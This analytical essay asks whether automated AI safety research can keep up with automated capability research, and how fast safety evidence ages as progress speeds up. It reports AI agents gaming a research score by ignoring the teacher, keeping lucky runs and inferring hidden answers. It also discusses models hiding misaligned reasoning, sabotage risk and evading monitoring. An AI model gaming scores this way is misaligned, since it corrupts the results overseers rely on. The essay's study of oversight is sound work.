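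Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" to mean work that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, as in philosophy. In AI safety, this includes working out how a future system might escape control and deciding whether all the evidence about a model justifies releasing it. He doesn't count relativity, though it was a conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could test its predictions. He thinks people have a weak record of evaluating conceptual research, since they often disagree about it for a very long time.

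Capability research also needs judgement, and AI agents that flatter or cheat would slow it down. But companies can usually recover more easily from mistakes in capability research than in safety research.

Companies can automate parts of safety work before agents have good judgement. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Hobbhahn (2025) distinguishes automating a process that people designed from automating the research itself, including coming up with ideas. He thinks many safety processes are ready for the first kind.

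### A forecast of which research speeds up first

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, an essay on an online forum, predicts that most areas of capability research will become ten times as fast as today before safety research does. It predicts only the order in which areas will reach that speed, not the dates. Its author thinks the order would be roughly the same for any speed-up between 2 and 30 times.

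The author rated ten research areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher ratings for areas that automation should speed up more easily. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT also rated them, and the author combined the two sets of ratings, giving more weight to the human ones. The table shows the two factors with the most weight and the overall score.

| Area | Quality of feedback | Freedom from compute limits | Overall |
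|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | | | |
| Inspecting models' internals | 3.88 | 7.88 | 5.53 |
| Alignment theory | 1.38 | 10.00 | 4.04 |
| Overseeing models more capable than people | 3.88 | 6.75 | 4.76 |
| Containing models that may be misaligned | 4.38 | 8.12 | 5.78 |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 3.62 | 7.62 | 5.93 |
| **Capability** | | | |
| Pretraining methods | 7.50 | 2.12 | 5.37 |
| Post-training methods | 7.38 | 4.38 | 6.21 |
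| Training data | 6.00 | 3.88 | 6.22 |
| Software that turns models into agents | 7.50 | 6.62 | 7.35 |
| Efficiency of training and running models | 9.12 | 5.25 | 7.09 |

Capability research averages 6.45 and safety research 5.21. Safety research has much worse feedback but depends less on chips, so the two factors in the table nearly cancel out. Most of the remaining gap comes from three other factors: capability research involves more routine engineering, companies have more reason to automate it, and misaligned AI systems would have less reason to sabotage it.

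The result therefore depends partly on the dispute about experimental compute. If the weight on compute rose from 2.5 to about 5.4 and the other weights stayed the same, the two averages would be equal. Someone who thinks capability research needs near-frontier experiments could reasonably choose a weight that high, and would then expect extra labour to help safety research at least as much as capability research.

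The author, who spent about a week on the forecast, calls the model highly uncertain and asks readers to take the conclusions lightly. The scores also don't measure how long safety research would lag behind, which could be a few months or several years.

In reply to a comment, the author accepted that the forecast assumes today's language models and would be much less relevant if progress came from a different paradigm. This limitation is important because existing safety methods would also be most likely to fail under a new paradigm.

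### Agents against a human baseline

The best evidence that safety research could keep up comes from experiments at Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open problem of how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for people supervising an AI system more capable than they are.

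The teacher had 0.5 billion weights and the student had 4 billion. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The researchers scored each training method by

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best accuracy is what the same student achieves when it trains on the correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best accuracy is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

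Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their code and findings, and recovered 0.97. Their 800 hours of agent time cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The comparison favours the agents. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they may have fitted their methods to that test.

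Some agents gamed the score. On a mathematics task, one ignored the teacher and had the student choose the most common answer, which was usually right. Others did many training runs and kept the one that scored highest by luck, or used repeated submissions to work out some of the hidden answers. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

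The agents' methods carried over only partly to other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, where the human baseline recovered about half as much. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but reduced performance in coding.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but according to the full study it had recovered 0.78, so the method that reached 0.97 may never have been tested on Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that they extracted the model's preferences too crudely and that a better approach might have worked.

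Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single objective score, and calls it "unusually well-suited to automation". The experiment shows that agents can quickly improve a score that matters to safety research, but it is much weaker evidence that they can do Carlsmith's other two kinds of research.

### Ten measurable failures

A larger study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, covered ten safety failures, including deception, jailbreaks and flattery. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to train each failure out of a small model. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the researchers rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general ability.

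For all ten failures, the best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For the seven failures on which people had submitted ideas, the agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. But the 28 researchers who supplied ideas had at most eight hours each and couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

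This time, the results at production scale were more encouraging. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full safety training. The agent was optimising for this audit, so the 65% may be inflated. The early version had also already received some safety-related training.

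If a new training method made models more deceptive in ways that existing tests could detect, agents like these might find a remedy within days. But the study didn't test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a company would need to know before relying on them. It also warns that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Testing each remedy would then take much longer, and safety research could fall behind capability research even if it kept improving.

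### Why testing may leave the hardest work to people

Suppose automated researchers invent a thousand ways to train an honest model, and a company chooses the one that scores best on a test of honesty. Someone still has to explain why a high score shows that the model is honest, even though the company chose the training method for its score.

Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton (2024) argue in *Automation collapse* that this work stays with people. They compare three ways of automating safety research:

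- People design the safety method and AI fills in the details.
- AI designs the method and people test the models it produces.
- AI designs the method and people check its reasoning as well as the test results.

One argument is that using an AI's safety method without understanding why it works still amounts to relying on a human-written method. People would have to trust the whole arrangement of agents, research environment and tests that produced the AI's method. Because people designed that arrangement, it is a human-written safety method too, and needs just as strong an argument that it would catch an unsafe model. Requiring people to understand why the AI's method works avoids this problem, but they then have to follow AI-written science that may be very hard to check.

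Irving, Korbak and Hilton accept that automated research of the second kind could still be much faster. They object only to the idea that it removes the need for a safety argument.

One reader replied that every test needs an argument connecting its result to a conclusion, and that this argument may sometimes be easy to make. Another asked why the third approach doesn't fail too, since people would also need grounds for believing they could recognise a bad argument. This objection seems right, and it makes the problem wider than the essay suggests.

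Carlsmith's plan is more hopeful. It would use automated researchers to improve the checking itself. For example, a company could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields reach the same results with the system's help. If they did, that would be evidence that people can judge research beyond their own expertise.

Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, propose similar experiments but doubt that existing methods are enough. Many of these methods divide a hard question into parts that people can judge, but provide no way to combine the answers when each is uncertain and several rest on the same assumption, as is often the case with the evidence for releasing a model.

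The effort needed for checking may also grow more slowly than the amount of research, because one good argument that a test is valid applies to every method people evaluate with it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to devise them. If that continues, a fairly small human staff could support a lot of automated safety research.

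This saving lasts only as long as the argument for the test holds. A new architecture or training method could make an old safety method fail and undermine the test researchers would use to choose its replacement. People would then have to work out a new argument before the agents' speed helped much.

### If capability research is ten times as fast and safety research three times

Suppose automation makes capability research ten times as fast as today and safety research three times as fast. What now counts as a year of capability progress would take 1.2 months. In that time, safety researchers would do what now takes them 3.6 months. So

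safety research per year of capability progress = 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3 of today's amount

Suppose automation made capability research ten times faster and safety research three times faster. After two years, capability research would have made as much progress as it would in 20 years at today's pace, and safety research as much as in six. Each advance in capability would therefore come with 70% less safety research than it does today.

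A company could restore today's ratio of safety progress to capability progress by pausing capability research for 2.8 months after every 1.2 months of work, which would reduce its average capability speed-up to three. It could instead move resources to safety research. Under Greenblatt's rough rule for combining labour and compute, raising the safety speed-up from three to ten would take 3.3 times as much of both labour and compute, or about nine times as much labour with the same compute. Moving automated researchers to safety would help only if they could do the work that was holding safety research back.

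Safety research might speed up only threefold even if agents were very good at most of it. By Amdahl's law, if agents do three-quarters of the work ten times as fast and people do the remaining quarter at their old speed, the research as a whole goes about three times as fast. Reducing people's share to a twentieth would raise the speed-up to about 6.9 times. The speed-up therefore depends heavily on how much of the judging and checking people still have to do.

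Nobody knows how much safety research a year of capability progress needs, so the 0.3 doesn't directly measure danger. A ratio below today's could be enough if one safety method worked for many models, but even today's ratio could be too low if new models needed entirely new methods.

### What companies could measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) recommends that companies track how much AI speeds up safety research compared with capability research. The simplest ways to do this are to test AI systems on both kinds of research and to ask safety and capability staff how much AI helps them. Staff can badly misjudge this, as METR's early-2025 trial found, but a survey could still be useful if both groups overestimate by about the same amount.

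A randomised trial would be better. A company could give the newest agents to some of its safety teams and some of its capability teams, chosen at random, and compare each group with similar teams that kept the older agents. The main difficulty would be measuring progress fairly for safety teams whose work has no score.

Companies already collect some of the figures needed to compare how much agents speed up safety and capability research. OpenAI publishes agent hours, experiments per researcher and success rates for its research organisation as a whole, without separating safety from capability. It also says it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". Publishing the figures separately would show whether agents help its safety researchers as much as its capability researchers.

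These figures measure effort, and a company could double its automated safety research without learning twice as much. A more informative measure would be the time between discovering a safety failure and finding a remedy that works on hidden tests and on a full-sized model. Companies could compare the change in that time with the acceleration factor for capability. They would need to report failures that have a ready-made score separately from those that don't, because fast progress on the first group could hide slow progress on the second.

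Researchers could record how many hours people spend checking each safety remedy. If the time per remedy fell and reviewers still caught deliberately planted errors, safety research could probably keep accelerating. If it stayed the same while the number of AI agents grew, the supply of human reviewers would soon limit progress.

Conceptual research is the hardest to measure. Alignment researchers interviewed by Transformer knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is ready to do alignment research, and no agreement on what would be good enough. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes and code from research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, then comparing the agents' progress with what people achieved. This would at least test judgement on questions that people have since answered.

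## How often safety evidence must be renewed when progress speeds up

Evaluators get most safety evidence by testing particular models, so it can go out of date even if safety research keeps up with capability research. The faster companies replace those models, the sooner they need new evidence. They can try to produce it more quickly, or hold new models back until it is ready.

### What a conclusion about one model covers

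In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic extended this conclusion only to future models within a stated scope. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low for all of these models.

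Anthropic based its argument on three claims about Opus 4. The model was unreliable on complex tasks, especially those that took more than tens of minutes of independent work. It could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

METR had doubts about the second and third claims, because a model might learn to hide simple misaligned reasoning by not writing it down. It set these doubts aside partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited. That reason could not last long as models improved, and Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days.

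To judge whether Opus 4.1 fell within the scope, METR used confidential details of how it differed from Opus 4. Anthropic also shared an estimate, which METR could not verify directly, of how much effective compute grew between models. Effective compute is the computing power a company would have needed to get the same result with a fixed set of algorithms, so it counts better methods as well as more chips.

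Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety conclusion covers models trained with up to four times as much effective compute, and that effective compute grows tenfold a year. The conclusion then lasts about seven months. If progress doubles in speed, the conclusion lasts three and a half months, and at ten times the speed, about three weeks.

A new model design could invalidate the conclusion sooner. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that the model did not do an especially large amount of computation between visible tokens. A looped model might violate that assumption without being more capable than Opus 4. Other items covered learning while in use, notes shared between many copies of the model, and training that rewarded the chain of thought for looking acceptable. Checking these assumptions can reveal that evidence has expired even when a model is still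 within a limit on effective compute.

Some safety evidence is useful only if the company knows how it trained the model. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Automated researchers could make such questions harder to answer by changing many more things in each training run, though they could also keep better records than people do.

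### How much progress fits into one assessment

METR's later assessment of AI research at Anthropic took 11 weeks. The amount of progress that a company makes during an assessment is

progress, in weeks at the old pace = length of the assessment × acceleration factor

Eleven weeks of assessment would span as much progress as 22 weeks did at the old pace if progress were twice as fast, and as much as 110 weeks did, or about two years, if it were ten times as fast.

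The full delay is longer because evidence is already ageing when reviewers receive it. Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026 covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR's review of the report's section on automated research came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after that period ended. By then, Anthropic had published system cards for two newer models, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

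Evaluators can work faster if they accept weaker evidence. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. It called the result a preliminary assessment and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. If AI progress became ten times faster, METR would have to finish its 11-week study in about eight days for the results to be as current as before the speedup.

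Mistakes also matter more when progress is fast. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against bioweapon requests did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) adds that the company had not noticed the gap earlier.

| Delay | Actual length | Progress at twice the old pace | Progress at ten times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
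| METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 20 weeks |
| METR's assessment of research at Anthropic | 11 weeks | 22 weeks | about 2 years |
| End of the period in the August report to METR's review | 16 weeks | 32 weeks | about 3 years |
| Gap in the bioweapon filters | 11 months | 22 months | about 9 years |

Some evidence comes only from using a model for a while. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR found the evidence inadequate, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. METR still accepted the conclusion, because its own later tests and the absence of public reports of such automation suggested the model wasn't capable of it. A company with tens of thousands of agents can gather a lot of experience in a week, but some problems take months to appear no matter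 how many agents are running.

A company can reuse some of its safety evidence when it develops a new model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four reasons to think that its models do not have severe, pervasive, undiscovered misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the way Anthropic trained these models, and an assessment of their alignment. The experiments could inform judgements about several generations, but Anthropic would have to repeat the assessment for each new model and reconsider the training argument whenever its methods changed. Experience with earlier models becomes less informative as new ones become less like them, and Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its case.

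Evaluators can also assess a company as a whole, as METR (2025) planned to do at regular intervals. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. This approach avoids starting a separate assessment for every release, but there is still a delay before the results are published. The month covered by the report ended on 16 March, and METR published the results in May.

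### Whether Anthropic had passed its own threshold

A company that measures its pace of progress can tell when its evidence is ageing faster. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing severe risks, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes two conditions in the July 2026 version:

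- Anthropic observes, or expects, overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In early November, it told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra thinks METR's estimate of the speed-up shows that Anthropic had already met it. This is a personal view, because Cotra had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the redacted evidence.

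In its review of the August report, METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the threshold but agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from them was low. A company can therefore cross the threshold, which is meant as an early warning, before its models become very dangerous.

The measured speed-up depends partly on which earlier rate is used for comparison. METR compared recent progress with progress over the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the threshold uses the fastest sustained rate. Suppose a capability score previously rose by an average of 15 points a year, and by 18 points a year during its fastest sustained period. A new rate of 29 points a year would be almost twice the average but only 1.6 times the fastest sustained rate.

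It also matters whether Anthropic compares its pace with an earlier period or with what it could do today without AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes the company's August statement as a comparison with today's pace without AI. METR's estimates imply that AI alone multiplied the pace by about 1.7, so the overall pace could have doubled since an earlier period even though AI alone did not double it.

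Cotra calculates how much AI would have to help researchers to double overall progress by itself. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If each contributes half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast:

(0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 3) = 2

If labour and experimental compute matter equally in finding those methods, and only labour increases, labour must rise ninefold (3²). Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, though Brinsa notes that METR treated this as very loose evidence.

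Kwa's estimate is much lower, with coding agents making each researcher about 2.5 times as productive. In Cotra's simple calculation, that increase would make methods improve about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress only 1.3 times as fast. If Kwa is right, either AI helps a great deal with work other than coding or it explains less of the acceleration than METR thinks, unless Cotra's formula is too simple.

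Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up research. A company that waits for proof could therefore pass the threshold long before it acts. Anthropic's policy lets the company act earlier, because it can count an acceleration that it expects but has not yet confirmed.

### Tests that stop being useful

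Faster progress also makes tests obsolete sooner. In August, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but ai.rud.is describes the company as noticeably less sure than before because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. In METR's original data, the time horizon of frontier models doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

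At that rate, a set of tests whose hardest task is eight times as long as models can manage would last a year, or six months if progress became twice as fast. The replacement tests would also take longer to prepare. If models can complete eight-hour tasks, a task eight times as long takes a person eight working days, and evaluators need several people to attempt it for a good comparison. METR had to estimate how long people would take on some of the tasks in its updated set.

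Models can't yet do much of the work of renewing safety evidence. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If models keep improving faster at tasks a computer can score than at deciding what to test, a company's automated researchers will produce new models faster than they produce useful tests of them.

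### Limits on progress until the evidence is ready

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that pretraining loss should inform shared safety standards. He proposed common limits that a company could not cross until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, which would tie progress directly to safety evidence.

Companies would then have to renew their evidence after a certain amount of progress, however long that took. If the limits were 0.05 apart, OpenAI would reach a new one about every two years and three months at the rate its loss fell before February 2026, and about every four months at the rate since then. If the safety evidence wasn't ready when it reached a limit, the company would have to wait.

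A limit on loss also has an advantage over a limit on training compute, which could miss much of the algorithmic progress that automated researchers make. One commenter quoted by Mowshowitz made this point but doubted that loss was exactly the right measure.

Kaplan objects that limits on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, and also points out that loss does not capture what models learn during that stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the example of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

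Companies could also game the measure by changing how they train a model or how they format the test text. A company near a limit would want a strong model to look weak, so it might, for example, leave out training text that resembles the test. The model would then predict the test badly but do everything else well. Raising the measured loss by 0.02 this way would hide about 11 months of progress at OpenAI's old rate, or seven weeks at its recent one.

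Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their levels. An independent body could make the levels comparable by running the measurement itself on a common test text that it keeps secret. That would also prevent tricks with formatting, though companies could still choose their training data with the limit in mind.

Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants to share data with OpenAI and others. The ability to evade monitoring is the most directly relevant to safety, because it could trigger a pause whether the cause was a new architecture, better pretraining or more reinforcement learning. The research speed-up is much harder to turn into a limit, as METR's wide range for Anthropic suggests. Combining measures would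 be harder to game than using loss alone, but companies would need to agree beforehand on what to do if the measures gave conflicting results.

### What outsiders would need to see

A limit offers little protection if only the company can tell whether it has crossed it. Chan and colleagues say existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what companies must measure. They recommend that policymakers consider requiring standard reports to governments and independent auditors. These would cover:

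- how far compute, data, human tasks and slow processes such as training runs hold back progress, and how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers;
- how much research AI does and how quickly AI is improving;
- how companies oversee their internal models, decide to use them more widely and respond to incidents.

They also suggest that governments pay for independent measurement and consider requiring evaluations by outside bodies. Governments would need to prepare these measures in advance, because an intelligence explosion could move faster than ordinary policymaking.

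Reports on internal use are especially important because a model can help build its successor before the public knows it exists. METR placed each unreleased model on its timeline by the date most Anthropic employees got access to it. Evaluators who wait for a public release may start after the model has done a lot of research.

When Anthropic published its measures of AI development, it said it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants AI legislation to include embedded evaluators, audits, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (discussed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Evaluators already working inside a company could begin examining a new model at once.

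METR had no such access when it reviewed how Anthropic's August report dealt with misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes that review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it did neither. Better access would not help the public much if companies kept and used those rights.

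### The cost of waiting

Holding progress back would also delay its benefits. Chan and colleagues say an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other technologies forward by years or decades.

Suppose a company used to produce a new generation of models every 26 weeks, and automation cuts this to 2.6 weeks. If each generation must then wait for an 11-week assessment, the full cycle takes 13.6 weeks. The company is then 1.9 times as fast as before automation, rather than ten times as fast. A level of ability that was ten years away at the old pace would arrive in a little over five years instead of one. The company could shorten the delay by developing the next generation during the assessment, but it would then be building on a model whose safety was still in doubt.

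A company that waits alone may also lose its lead to one that doesn't. Pachocki accepted a smaller disadvantage of this kind when he published OpenAI's loss figures, which he said gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Shared limits would spread the disadvantage more evenly, but only among the companies and countries that followed them.

A government could also abuse the power to stop AI development. It could delay a company it disliked while approving a friendly one, or stop private research while secretly continuing its own. Chan and colleagues warn that people with privileged or secret access to frontier systems could threaten existing institutions, and that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Officials who gained such access through safety oversight could pose the same danger.

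Clear rules set in advance, several independent auditors and public reports would make this kind of abuse harder. But publishing enough detail for outsiders to check a government's decisions could help other developers move faster, when the limits are meant to slow progress. Anthropic made its redactions because of this risk.
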